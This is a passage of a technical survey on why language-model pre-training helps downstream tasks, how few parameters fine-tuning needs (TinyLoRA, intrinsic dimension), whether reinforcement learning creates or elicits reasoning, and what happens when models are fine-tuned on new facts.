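Suppose there are only two words and two states. The state "praise" produces "good" 80% of the time, and the state "complaint" produces it 30% of the time. If a model gives "good" a probability of 55%, the two states must be equally likely, because 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.55. In general, the token probabilities equal a matrix times the state probabilities. If the columns of this matrix are linearly independent, a linear function can recover the state probabilities from the token probabilities. Training a linear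 classifier on the model's output, which Wei and colleagues call head tuning, can then find the label, so they prove naturalness instead of assuming it.

This result requires a strong assumption about the text. The columns can be independent only if there are no more hidden states than tokens, but Wei and colleagues expect realistic text to have more hidden states than tokens. They showed that a weaker assumption is enough for prompt tuning, which also trains a vector placed before the input. The learned vector can rule out states that don't matter to the task, so only the columns for the remaining states need to be independent. Both results assume that the pre-trained model predicts every token's probability exactly, whereas Saunshi and colleagues allow for errors.

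### How pre-training saves labelled examples

Earlier theories of transfer required many different pre-training tasks, but a language model has only one. *Blessing of Class Diversity in Pre-training* (Zhao, Chen and Du, 2023) showed that a single task with many possible answers can take their place. BERT chooses among about 30,000 tokens, each with its own vector in the last layer. If these vectors cover every direction of the 768-dimensional representation, an error in any direction makes some predictions worse, so the pre-training loss penalizes it. The paper measures this coverage by the smallest singular value of the last layer. If that value were zero, some direction would have no effect on any prediction, and the paper's bound on downstream error would give no guarantee.

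In their simplest case, the model reduces an input of d numbers to r useful ones. With n pre-training examples and m labelled ones, the excess classification loss is at most about

√(dr²/n) + √(r/m)

leaving out constants and logarithms. Without pre-training, the figure is √(d/m). With d = 10,000, r = 10, n = 100 million and m = 1,000, the two figures are 0.2 and 3.2. The labelled examples only have to teach the model how to use 10 numbers, because it has already learned which 10 matter.

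However, the theorem assumes that the same representation is best for both pre-training and the later task. It shows how many labels sharing that representation saves, but not why a representation learned by predicting text should suit the later task.

In *Why pre-training is beneficial for downstream classification tasks?*, Jiang, Cheng and Li (2024) found a related effect in trained networks, mostly image classifiers but also BERT. They measured interactions between parts of an input. In "he has a green thumb", for example, "green" and "thumb" together suggest a good gardener, which neither word does alone. Fine-tuned networks kept only a modest share of the pre-trained networks' interactions, but networks trained from scratch on the smaller labelled datasets learned few of the interactions that were kept.

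### Equal loss and unequal results

In *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022) tested whether models with the same pre-training loss are equally useful for other tasks. They used artificial sentences from a random grammar. Because they knew the grammar, they could calculate the true token probabilities and the lowest possible loss, 3.196. They pre-trained models to fill in masked tokens, then trained linear classifiers to identify the grammatical symbols at certain places in a sentence's structure.

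| What the classifier receives | Pre-training loss | Task A (%) | Task B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vectors from an ordinary transformer | 3.204 | 89.9 | 49.2 |
| Vectors from a transformer trained to transfer badly | 3.206 | 83.1 | 42.3 |
| The true token probabilities | 3.196 | 71.2 | 39.7 |

For the second row, Liu and colleagues added a training objective that made the model's vectors less useful for such tasks while keeping its loss nearly the same. The third row is stronger evidence against the theory. The true probabilities gave the worst results, even though they have no excess loss and a natural task is by definition one that a linear rule can solve from them.

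This is consistent with the theorem by Saunshi and colleagues, because the bound includes τ, which must be large for these tasks. But the theorem therefore cannot explain why the ordinary transformer did so well. A linear classifier could recover the grammar more easily from the transformer's vectors than from the true probabilities.

A low loss alone can guarantee only what a classifier can extract from the model's output probabilities. The loss depends only on those probabilities, and networks can compute the same probabilities through different hidden layers. Whether the hidden layers offer more depends on which of the many networks with that loss the training finds. Erhan and colleagues had seen something similar when networks with equal training loss differed because of their starting weights.

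Liu and colleagues also found that accuracy kept rising after the pre-training loss had levelled off, and that larger models did better at almost the same loss. They suggest that training favours flat solutions, where small changes to the parameters hardly raise the loss. Text is never fully predictable, so each batch of examples still shifts the parameters randomly, even at the lowest possible loss. They proved that, under certain conditions and with a very small learning rate, these random shifts gradually move the network towards flatter solutions.

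In Liu and colleagues' experiments, models were also more useful for other tasks when the loss around them was flatter. On a third task, the ordinary transformer scored 55.7% and the one trained to transfer badly scored 50.2%, and the loss curved more than twice as sharply around the second. This is a correlation, and they proved a link between flatness and usefulness only for a one-layer network and an artificial language made of brackets.

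The effect was clearest close to the lowest possible loss, which Liu and colleagues say is hard to reach on real large-scale data. In practice, a lower loss usually does go with better results, but there are exceptions in real models too. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models under Continued Pretraining for Language Adaptation* (2025) reports that including some English text when continuing to pre-train Llama 2 7B for a new language made no difference to the loss on held-out text but was critical for downstream tasks. These models were trained on different data, so the comparison is less clean than the one with artificial grammar.

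### Generation, reasoning and the weights themselves

The theorems discussed so far concern classification with frozen pre-trained weights. Newer theorems cover some current uses of language models, under different restrictions.

*Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025) proves, for recurrent networks rather than transformers, that minimising the next-token loss is enough to make the next k tokens a model generates hard to distinguish statistically from real text. If the training text contains common misconceptions, a model whose output resembles it will repeat them.

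In *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning*, Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues (2025) explain why models can adapt to a task from the prompt, without further training. Text comes from many kinds of sources, so a good predictor has to infer from the earlier tokens which kind produced the text. Their results apply to tasks like those in the pre-training data.

*The Coverage Principle* (2025) replaces the average loss with coverage, which measures whether a model gives good answers enough probability to appear within a reasonable number of attempts. Reinforcement learning needs good answers to appear because it can only reward what the model produces. The paper gives theoretical support to the finding that more pre-training can lower the loss but also reduce the chance that at least one of N attempts is correct. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*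 (2025) analyses pre-training and reinforcement learning together, but its proofs use simple linear models that learn from short and long solutions to an artificial problem.

None of these theorems guarantees that a large language model's answers will be true, or that it will solve a given reasoning problem. They also don't describe what particular weights contain. If two models give the same probabilities but store the capital of France in different layers, a theorem about loss does not distinguish them. The theorems about storing facts do describe individual weight matrices, but no one has yet combined the two kinds of theory. Almost all the theorems in this section also assume that the pre-trained weights stay fixed, so they don't explain how weights change during fine-tuning.

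## How little a model must change to learn a task

Fine-tuning usually adjusts millions or billions of parameters, but some tasks need far fewer. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) raised the maths scores of a 7-billion-parameter model by training 13 parameters. At 16 bits each, these take up 26 bytes, or 208 bits, enough to store about 23 founding years. An update this small can hold little new knowledge, so the model must already have had most of what it needed.

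Alibaba had already fine-tuned the starting model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, to follow instructions, so the 13 numbers came on top of a much larger update.

### Low-rank updates

The method builds on LoRA, which freezes a weight matrix W and adds the product of two thin matrices:

W′ = W + AB

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains 16.8 million numbers. A has 4,096 rows and r columns, and B has r rows and 4,096 columns, where r is the rank of the update. With r = 1, LoRA trains only 8,192 numbers for this matrix. Applied at the same rank to all the matrices of Meta's Llama 3 8B, LoRA still trains about 3 million numbers.

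A later method, LoRA-XS, uses the singular value decomposition, which writes any matrix as a sum of rank-one terms ordered from strongest to weakest. LoRA-XS takes the r strongest terms of W, written together as UΣVᵀ, and trains only a small r × r matrix R between them:

W′ = W + UΣRVᵀ

With r = 1, R is a single number, and setting it to 0.1 increases the strongest term of W by 10%. With r = 2, R can also connect the input direction of one term to the output direction of the other.

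LoRA-XS needs at least one number per matrix. Llama 3 70B has 80 layers with seven such matrices each, so the minimum is 560. Morris and colleagues went lower with TinyLoRA, which replaces R with a weighted sum of fixed random matrices:

W′ = W + UΣ(c₁P₁ + c₂P₂ + …)Vᵀ

Training changes only the weights c₁, c₂ and so on, and many matrices can share them, so the whole update can consist of one number. Changing that number changes every matrix that shares it, but only along directions already prominent in that matrix.

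### Scores by number of trained parameters

Morris and colleagues trained with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning. The model writes several solutions to each problem, and a program checks the final answers. Each solution gets a score of

(reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

where the average covers all solutions to the same problem. If one of four solutions is right, it scores 1.73 and the others score −0.58, so training makes the right one more likely. If all four are wrong, the model learns nothing from that problem.

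The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct after training on difficult maths problems. GSM8K contains school-level word problems, and MATH500 and AIME24 contain competition problems. The average covers these three tests and three others, and the last column gives each row's average gain as a share of full fine-tuning's.

| Trained parameters | GSM8K (%) | MATH500 (%) | AIME24 (%) | Average of six tests (%) | Share of full gain (%) |
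|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.2 | 64.6 | 3.3 | 40.3 | 0 |
| 13 | 91.8 | 74.6 | 16.0 | 50.1 | 66 |
| 196 | 92.2 | 76.6 | 16.7 | 53.2 | 87 |
| 392 | 92.2 | 77.0 | 16.7 | 54.4 | 95 |
| 100,352 | 92.8 | 78.0 | 16.7 | 54.6 | 96 |
| 7.6 billion (all) | 91.7 | 78.2 | 20.0 | 55.2 | 100 |

In another experiment, the researchers trained the same model on GSM8K alone. They report that training 13 parameters raised accuracy from 76% to 91%, and training 120 raised it to 95%. Training a single parameter added about 4 points.

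The 76% conflicts with the 88.2% in the table. The table's first and last rows come from a different research group, which may have used different prompts or rules for reading answers. If the starting point is 88.2%, training 13 parameters adds only 3.6 points on GSM8K, so the 10-point gain on MATH500 is better evidence.

### Imitation, smaller models and other model families

The method works much worse when the model learns by imitating written solutions. On GSM8K, imitation reached 83% with 13 parameters and 84% with 120, and it worked best with at least a million.

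Smaller models also need larger updates. In Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, training 16 parameters brought 29% of the full gain, and reaching 80% took 252. Llama models needed about ten times as many parameters as Qwen models for the same performance, and barely improved with fewer than five. Morris and colleagues suggest that Qwen's pre-training data may have included similar problems. They tested only maths, so the results may not carry over to subjects such as science or creative writing.

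One explanation for the weakness of imitation is that the model has to learn every detail of a written solution, including those that don't matter, such as its exact wording. A reward provides at most one bit per attempt, which depends only on whether the answer is right. Over many attempts, the effects of features associated with correct answers add up, while the rest cancel out.

However, later work suggests that the amount of information in the training signal is not the whole explanation. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained TinyLoRA by on-policy distillation, in which the model writes its own answers and a teacher model gives feedback on every token. This feedback is much denser than a reward, but on maths it led to training rewards about 10% higher than direct reinforcement learning did. The model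 may benefit from learning from its own outputs. Morris and colleagues used solutions from the dataset for imitation, and they acknowledge that training on the model's own outputs might change the result.

### Intrinsic dimension

The idea that fine-tuning needs few parameters is older than TinyLoRA. Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, measured how few random directions are enough. They wrote the parameters as

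θ = θ₀ + Pz

where θ₀ contains the D pre-trained parameters, z contains d trainable numbers, and P is a fixed random map from d dimensions to D. The intrinsic dimension, d₉₀, is the smallest d that reaches 90% of the score of full fine-tuning.

For RoBERTa-Large, a model with about 355 million parameters, d₉₀ was 207 on the task of judging whether two sentences mean the same thing, with about 3,700 examples. On a similar task with 363,000 pairs of questions, it was 774. For the smaller BERT-Base, d₉₀ was 1,608 on the first task and 8,030 on the second.

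Training along random directions can work only if good solutions are plentiful. In three-dimensional space, a random line almost always hits a given plane but misses a given line. Similarly, in D-dimensional space, a random d-dimensional subspace can be expected to meet a flat set of solutions only if that set has at least D − d dimensions. Real solution sets are curved, so this is only a rough guide, but it suggests that the set of good solutions for RoBERTa-Large has only about 200 fewer dimensions than the full space of its 355 million parameters.

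Aghajanyan and colleagues pre-trained a RoBERTa-Base model and found that d₉₀ for all six tasks they tested fell throughout pre-training, although pre-training used none of those tasks. Larger models also tended to have a lower d₉₀, but that comparison is less controlled because it used existing models with different training methods.

The 207 and the 13 are not directly comparable, because reaching 90% of a score can be much easier than gaining 90% of the improvement. If a model starts at 76% and full fine-tuning reaches 95%, then 90% of the final score is 85.5%, which is only half the gain. But 207 is also an upper limit, since fewer numbers might be enough with better-chosen directions.

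The form of the training examples also affects how many parameters are needed. Prasad, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality*, fine-tuned Google's Gemma 3 4B to imitate solutions to the GSM8K problems and looked for the smallest LoRA update that reached a fixed accuracy on the training problems. With bare answers, the update needed 5.2 billion parameters. This is more than the model itself has, because a full-rank LoRA trains two matrices for each original one. With written reasoning from a larger Gemma model, the update needed 2 million. Adding eight irrelevant steps to short solutions raised the number from 4 million to 2 billion. Across 14 kinds of solution, those that needed fewer parameters almost always led to better results on new problems, with a rank correlation of 0.93.

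### What a short update guarantees

A small update also limits how much a model can overfit, meaning do well on training problems but badly on new ones. Zhu and colleagues proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

accuracy on new problems ≥ accuracy on training problems − (1 + 1/√n) √((C ln 2 + 2 ln C + ln(2/δ)) / 2m)

Here C is the size of the update in bits, m is the number of training problems, and n is the number of solutions sampled for each. There are only 2^C possible updates of C bits, so it is unlikely that any of them does well on thousands of training problems by luck.

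For an update of 208 bits and 7,500 problems, with many samples and δ = 5%, the last term is about 0.10, so accuracy on new problems is at most about 10 points lower than in training. For 3 million LoRA parameters of 16 bits each, the term is 47, so the bound is useless. Zhu and colleagues compressed their updates heavily and obtained guarantees within 6–11% of the fine-tuned models' measured accuracy.

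The guarantee applies only to problems from the same source as the training problems. It also requires that the starting model has not already learned from those problems, which is uncertain for Qwen.

### Good solutions close to the pre-trained weights

Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, looked for good solutions by adding random noise to all of a model's parameters. They define solution density as the probability that

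s(θ + ε) ≥ s(θ) + g

where s is the score on a task, g is the required gain, and ε is normally distributed noise, here with a standard deviation of 0.001 for each parameter. In Qwen2.5 models with between 0.5 and 32 billion parameters, the density rose steadily with size.

The improved models were mostly specialists, since a change that helped most on one task often hurt performance on others, especially in larger models. This is consistent with the evidence that pre-training finds flat solutions, because the pre-training loss is an average over many kinds of text and can stay flat while accuracy on individual tasks goes up or down.

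Gan and Isola reproduced the effect in a small network that predicts the next value of a curve, and tested it on a straight line. Without pre-training, random changes to the network's parameters had almost no effect. After pre-training on many kinds of curve, different changes produced different continuations, some of them close to the line. After pre-training on straight lines alone, the network was already almost perfect, so random changes could barely improve it. This suggests that the effect depends on varied pre-training data.

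They then used random noise to train models, by trying thousands of random changes, keeping the best 50 and combining the resulting models' answers by vote. With equal training compute, this method mostly matched or beat reinforcement learning in models with up to 8 billion parameters. The comparison favours the random method, however, because the models it was compared with answered only once, and they also improved with voting.

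Many of the gains also came from formatting. On 12.3% of GSM8K test problems, the random method gave the right answer where Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct had given a wrong one. On another 19.0%, the original answer was right but in a format that the checker rejected. Much of GRPO's gain also came from formatting. Some of the improvement from training 13 parameters could therefore have the same cause, particularly on GSM8K, where the reported starting score differs by 12 points between evaluations.

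In *How Low Can You Go*, Kulkarni, Sartor and colleagues (2026) give further evidence that good parameter settings are easy to find. They trained TinyLoRA on ten models from four families using Bayesian optimization, which tries a setting, measures its accuracy and uses the results so far to choose the next one. With up to four parameters, this method matched or beat GRPO on average, using about 30% of the training computation and no gradients. When they directly optimized the accuracy of the model's most probable answers, the method passed GRPO's final accuracy after about 2,000 generated solutions, while GRPO needed 101,000 to reach it.

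### Eliciting ability or creating it

These results raise the question of whether fine-tuning creates new abilities or only brings out existing ones. In 2023, Zhou and colleagues proposed that a model gains its knowledge and abilities almost entirely in pre-training, and that fine-tuning mainly teaches it the style and format people want. They called this the superficial alignment hypothesis. Their main evidence was that fine-tuning on about 1,000 carefully chosen examples can turn a base model into a capable assistant.

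In *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Zhao, Gong and colleagues (2026) cite studies in which fine-tuning mostly changed the probabilities of stylistic words. They also compared base and fine-tuned models and found that activations and attention weights changed most in the last layers. But the layers that change most are not necessarily the most useful ones to train. When the team fine-tuned only some layers of OLMo2-7B, the middle ones gave the best result on GSM8K, 37.5%, compared with 28% for LoRA on all layers.

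A small number of training examples is also weak evidence that the model changed only superficially. A thousand long answers contain far more information than 208 bits, and learning to chat well is different from learning to solve hard problems.

Shao and colleagues found in 2025 that reinforcement learning with random or otherwise spurious rewards can sometimes improve a model. A random reward contains no information about which answers are right, so the improvement must come from elsewhere. Gan and Isola offer a partial explanation: on some tasks, most random changes to the weights raise accuracy, so a step in an arbitrary direction is likely to help. Experiments on reinforcement learning therefore need to compare real rewards with random ones.

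Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested more directly whether the base model could already solve the same problems. They measured pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 5% of the time. After training, it solves one 90% of the time and never solves the other. Its average pass@1 rises from 5% to 45%, but its pass@128 falls from 99.9% to 50%.

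The researchers saw this pattern in Qwen2.5 models with up to 32 billion parameters and in Llama 3.1 8B. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them after tens or hundreds. On one maths benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model scored about 9 points higher with 128 attempts. The trained models' solutions were also reasonably probable under the base models. Distillation, in which a model imitates a stronger teacher, did extend the range of problems the model could solve.

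Lucky guesses could inflate pass@k, so Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest GSM8K problems that the models had solved. The base and trained models had each solved 25 of these. The base model gave at least one valid chain of reasoning for 24 of its 25, and the trained model for 23. Programming tasks, where guessing rarely passes all the tests, showed the same trend.

*The Coverage Principle* suggests that reinforcement learning might stay within these limits because it can reward only what the model already produces. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) also argues that reinforcement learning selects among existing behaviours. In that paper, a LoRA update to less than 0.5% of the parameters was enough to match the accuracy of models trained with reinforcement learning.

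Others attribute the limit to how researchers have trained these models. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning with a curriculum, which controls the order or difficulty of the problems, can extend a model's reasoning beyond that of its base model. Yue and colleagues themselves think longer training, better exploration and interaction over many turns might add new abilities.

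Longer training could do this by making each step of a long problem more reliable. Suppose a problem takes 100 steps and the base model gets each one right half the time. It would solve the whole problem about once in 10³⁰ attempts. If training raises the success rate per step to 99%, the model solves the problem 37% of the time. Training could get there by starting with shorter problems, where some attempts succeed. Even if training only elicits steps the base model could already do, the ability to solve the whole problem is new for practical purposes, because no realistic number of attempts by the base model would have produced a complete solution.

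### Fine-tuning as a linear model

Theories of fine-tuning ask a related question, whether training reuses the features a network already has or learns new ones. The simplest is the kernel view, which assumes that the parameters move so little that the output is close to a linear function of the change:

f(x; θ₀ + Δ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + g(x) · Δ

Here Δ is the change in the parameters and g(x) is the gradient, which measures how the output for x responds to each parameter. The gradients stay fixed, so fine-tuning only learns how to combine features that pre-training has determined. A training step on one example x′ changes the output for x in proportion to g(x) · g(x′), a kernel that measures how similar the two inputs are, as represented by their gradients.

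For example, suppose the output is the product of two weights that both start at 1. Raising each by 0.01 gives 1.0201, which the linear formula approximates as 1.02. Raising each by 1 gives 4, but the formula gives 3, so the approximation fails when weights move far. Training few parameters doesn't guarantee that the weights move only a little, because a single TinyLoRA parameter can change many matrices by a large amount.

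Malladi and colleagues applied this view to language models in 2022. Their proofs cover infinitely wide networks fine-tuned with prompts that make the task resemble pre-training. Boursier and Flammarion (2026) point out in *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks* that such linear theories cannot describe how a network learns new features.

### Reused, refined and new features

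*A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (Anguita, Locatello and colleagues, 2026) describes when each kind of learning happens in diagonal linear networks. These networks output a weighted sum of their inputs, where each input's effective weight is a product of weights from two layers. When many solutions fit the fine-tuning data, training converges to the one with the smallest penalty, and the penalty depends on how the network was initialised.

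Suppose pre-training gave two inputs the weights 4 and 1. Fine-tuning uses one example, with inputs 1 and 2 and a target of 2. Any weights β₁ and β₂ with β₁ + 2β₂ = 2 fit this example, and three extreme cases lead to different choices among them.

| Kind of fine-tuning | Penalty | Weights chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Learns a few features, whatever pre-training found | sum of absolute weights | (0, 1) |
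| Reuses pre-trained features | sum of squared weights, each divided by its absolute pre-trained weight | (1, 0.5) |
| Ignores pre-training and spreads the weight | sum of squared weights | (0.4, 0.8) |

In a fourth case, between these extremes, the network reuses its pre-trained features but also refines them, for example by relying mostly on the few the task requires. Anguita and colleagues proved that a network's bias toward pre-trained features and its bias toward using few features can't both be at their strongest. Smaller initial weights in the earlier layer help it reach a useful compromise between the two. Smaller initial weights in the early layers also improved fine-tuning in a larger image network.

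The formula for the penalty is a theorem, but the formula for the error on new data relies on the replica method from statistical physics, which is not fully rigorous. Simulations agreed with the second formula.

Boursier and Flammarion proved that fine-tuning can add a new feature while keeping the old ones. They studied a two-layer network of ReLU neurons, which output zero when their input is negative. The task depends on m + 1 directions in a d-dimensional input. The network learned m of them in pre-training, and one unused neuron starts with a tiny weight vector in a random direction.

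In their method, the output layer adapts much faster than the hidden layer. Each hidden neuron then turns at a rate inversely proportional to its squared length. An unused neuron of length 0.01 turns 10,000 times faster than one of length 1, so it can find the new direction before the others have moved noticeably. Finding it takes a number of examples proportional to d, however many features the network already has. Learning everything from scratch would take at least on the order of md examples.

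The proof assumes normally distributed inputs, perpendicular features, perfect pre-training and d much larger than m². It covers the limit where the output layer adapts infinitely faster than the other layer and the unused neuron starts with almost zero length. In an experiment with m = 20, d = 500 and 4,000 examples, the method learned the new feature and left the old ones almost unchanged. Ordinary fine-tuning, which uses one learning rate for both layers, distorted the old features and did worse on new data.

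*High-Dimensional Theory of LoRA Fine-Tuning in a Solvable Attention Model* (Duranthon, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová, 2026) analyses a rank-one update to a single attention head that has random inputs and uses the same matrix for keys and queries. In this setting, the number of pre-training examples grows with the square of the input dimension, while the number of fine-tuning examples grows only in proportion to it.

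Duranthon and colleagues found that errors left over from pre-training act like extra noise during fine-tuning, so a better pre-trained model needs fewer examples to learn the update well. They also found that, in some cases, low error on new data did not coincide with accurate recovery of the true update. Their theory is the closest of these to TinyLoRA, but its update still has as many trainable numbers as the input has dimensions, and the model learns from correct outputs rather than rewards.

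## Teaching a model new facts by fine-tuning

Fine-tuning 13 numbers can improve a model's maths because the model already has most of the skill, but to teach a model new facts, fine-tuning has to store each one in the weights. In *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*, Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned six models on about 1,000 new facts at a time. The models could repeat at least 97% of the facts, but they correctly answered at most 18% of the questions that required chaining two of them.

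### Memorizing a fact and using it

Dai and colleagues used LoRA to fine-tune Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on questions about single facts from two databases, one biomedical and one academic. Before fine-tuning, the models answered only 3.8–6.0% of such questions correctly. After fine-tuning, Dai and colleagues tested them on two kinds of question that the models had not seen.

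In a chaining question, the answer to one part is the subject of the next. For example, the model learns that the protein IGFBP3 is expressed in the embryo and that the drug mecasermin targets IGFBP3. The model is then tested on which drug targets the proteins expressed in the embryo.

An intersection question asks what two entities have in common. For example, the model learns that the protein ALB carries the drug acitretin, that ALB also carries propiolactone, and that tinnitus is a side effect of acitretin. The test asks which protein carries both drugs. This is much easier, because the model can answer by recalling what it learned about either drug alone.

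Dai and colleagues use the term Knowing–Using Gap for the difference between memorizing facts and using them. They measure it as a difference in accuracy at the end of training and as a delay. To measure the delay, they trained on the facts for one question at a time. Qwen2.5 1.5B memorized the facts for a chaining question after 10.9 epochs (passes through the training data) on average. In the runs where it learned to answer the question reliably, doing so took 16.9 epochs. After 30 epochs, it answered the question in 33% of runs. Fine-tuning all the weights raised this to 59%.

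### Copying a representation to another layer

Dai and colleagues use self-patching, a form of activation patching that needs only one prompt, to test whether a model has the information it needs for a question it gets wrong. For the embryo question, they run the model and save the residual stream at "embryo" after one layer, such as layer 24. They then run the same question again, replace the stream at "embryo" after another layer, such as layer 12, with the saved vector, and let the remaining layers run. They repeat this for every pair of layers. Because the patch brings in nothing from another prompt, a right answer suggests that the model already had the information but in the wrong layer.

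The table shows chaining accuracy after training on about 1,000 facts at once. With patching, a question counts as answered if any pair of layers gives the right answer.

| Model | Biomedical (%) | Biomedical, best pair (%) | Academic (%) | Academic, best pair (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 7.8 | 44.0 | 4.6 | 28.6 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 11.4 | 54.2 | 5.2 | 28.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 12.4 | 50.4 | 6.8 | 31.0 |
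| Llama 3.2 1B | 10.2 | 31.6 | 8.2 | 18.2 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 12.6 | 40.4 | 6.4 | 24.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18.2 | 45.8 | 7.2 | 22.2 |

Accuracy rose by a factor of 2.2 to 6.2. The most effective patches moved the vector from an early or late layer into a middle one. Dai and colleagues infer that fine-tuning stores facts in layers where the model can recall them directly, but doesn't make them available in the middle layers, where it works on multi-step questions. Once the model has memorized the facts, the training loss is close to zero, so further training does little to change this.

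Two other papers explain similar results differently. *Hopping Too Late* (2024) copied vectors from later layers to earlier ones and found that this often repaired two-step questions. It argues that the model works out the first step so late that the remaining layers no longer contain the facts for the second. This doesn't fit the cases where copying a vector from an early layer worked. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) suggests instead that the later vector makes the early layers more likely to recall the final answer. Copying a vector from layer 24 to layer 12 also sends it through the layers in between a second time, so some of the benefit could come from the extra computation.

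### How much comes from choosing the best pair

The best pair of layers is chosen separately for each question, so some right answers could be due to luck. Qwen2.5 3B has 36 layers, which gives 1,260 ways to copy a vector from one layer to a different one.

To test whether self-patching succeeds by luck, Dai and colleagues inserted the vector of an entity from an unrelated question. In Qwen2.5 3B, this raised chaining accuracy from 11.4% to 18.4%, far less than the 54.2% from self-patching. But they always copied the unrelated vector into the same layer it came from, so this control had only 36 chances per question, while self-patching had 1,260. The control corrected 8% of the model's wrong answers, and self-patching corrected 48%. If each attempt succeeded independently, the control would correct 94% with 1,260 chances. That estimate is much too high, because neighbouring layers give similar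 results, but the control still doesn't show how much of the rise from self-patching is luck.

A fairer control compares self-patching at the entity's name with self-patching at a random position. On questions that Qwen2.5 7B never learned to answer, the name scored 0.64 and the random position 0.14. A name often has several tokens, so patching it may change more of the computation, but the difference is large. The researchers also took the vector for "embryo" from the single-fact question the model had trained on and put it into the chaining question. Mostly the same layer pairs worked (correlation 0.80), which chance would not produce.

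The best test would be to choose a layer pair on some questions and measure its effect on others, using an unrelated vector copied through the same pair as a control. *When Do Composition Errors Change Decisions?* (2026) did this for patches at the last token of a prompt, trying 78 pairs and retesting the best two. Copying from layer 16 to layer 13 beat the control by 7.7 percentage points in the first run, 2.8 in the second and 8.6 in the third, which used new questions. Copying from layer 19 to layer 10 beat it by 1.4 and 8.8 points in the first two runs, then fell 1.0 point below it in the third. With a fair control, the effect was small and the best pair changed between runs. Patches at the entity may work better, but the gains in the table are best read as an upper limit.

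### Training two layers to agree

Dai and colleagues also turned their diagnosis into a training method. While the model learns single facts, an extra term in the loss pulls the entity's vector in a middle layer towards its vector in a later one:

loss = ordinary loss + λ ‖h_middle − h_late‖² / ‖h_late‖²

The gradient treats h_late as a constant, and λ sets the strength of the pull. The middle layer is halfway through the network, and the later layer is three quarters of the way through. The table shows biomedical chaining accuracy with λ = 1 and no patching, averaged over three runs.

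| Model | Ordinary fine-tuning (%) | With the extra term (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 8.5 | 16.6 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 9.6 | 18.7 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 8.9 | 10.6 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 13.2 | 15.7 |

The models still memorized about 98% of the facts. Because this method can't use a different pair for each question, its gains of 2 to 9 points are more trustworthy than the 21 to 43 points from patching the same four models. However, the researchers chose the pair by testing a few on Qwen2.5 3B with the same questions, which may inflate the Qwen results. The Llama models were tested on different questions and gained less.

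Further tests on Qwen2.5 3B support only part of the diagnosis. Applying the extra term to the tokens just before the entity had no effect, so it matters which tokens the term is applied to. But pulling layer 18 towards layer 11 worked about as well as pulling layer 11 towards layer 18 (15.9% and 15.3%), so the benefit doesn't depend on moving information from late layers to earlier ones.

### Known and unknown examples

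Dai and colleagues judged their facts to be new because the base models rarely answered correctly when asked once. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) had checked much more thoroughly in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*. They gave Google's PaLM 2-S each question with ten different sets of worked examples. For each set, they recorded the model's most probable answer and 16 random samples. They used these 170 answers per question to sort the questions into four categories.

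| Category | When the model is right | Example | Share of questions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | Its most probable answer is always right | Who founded Science of Mind? (Ernest Holmes) | 24 |
| Maybe known | Its most probable answer is sometimes right | What is the capital of Toledo District? (Punta Gorda) | 23 |
| Weakly known | Only random samples are ever right | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? (journalist) | 17 |
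| Unknown | None of the 170 answers is right | Where is Benedict located? (Hubbard County) | 36 |

They then fine-tuned the model on different mixtures of known and unknown examples and tested it on other facts. The model learned the unknown examples much more slowly. As it learned them, it made more mistakes on the test, and a simple linear formula fitted the results well:

test accuracy (%) = 36.9 + 7.3k − 8.3u

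Here k and u are the known and unknown examples that the model has learned so far, each as a share of all the training examples. If half of the examples are unknown, learning all of them should lower accuracy by 8.3 × 0.5, or about 4 points. In the experiment, accuracy fell from 43.0% at its best to 38.8% at the end of training. Accuracy also fell on relations that were not in the training data. When all the training examples were unknown, accuracy on highly known facts fell from 95.6% to 55.8% between the best point and the end of training.

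Stopping early avoided most of the damage because by then the model had learned most of the known examples but few of the unknown ones. Leaving out the unknown examples also worked. A third remedy was to replace the answers in the unknown examples with "I don't know". The model then answered only 58.7% of the questions and got 61.8% of those right, so it answered 36% of all questions correctly instead of 43%.

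Training on maybe-known examples gave the highest accuracy, 43.6%, compared with 40.5% for highly known ones. Most of the gain came from better recall of other maybe-known facts. Both sets taught the same question format, so fine-tuning must have taught the model more than format.

### What later studies confirmed and changed

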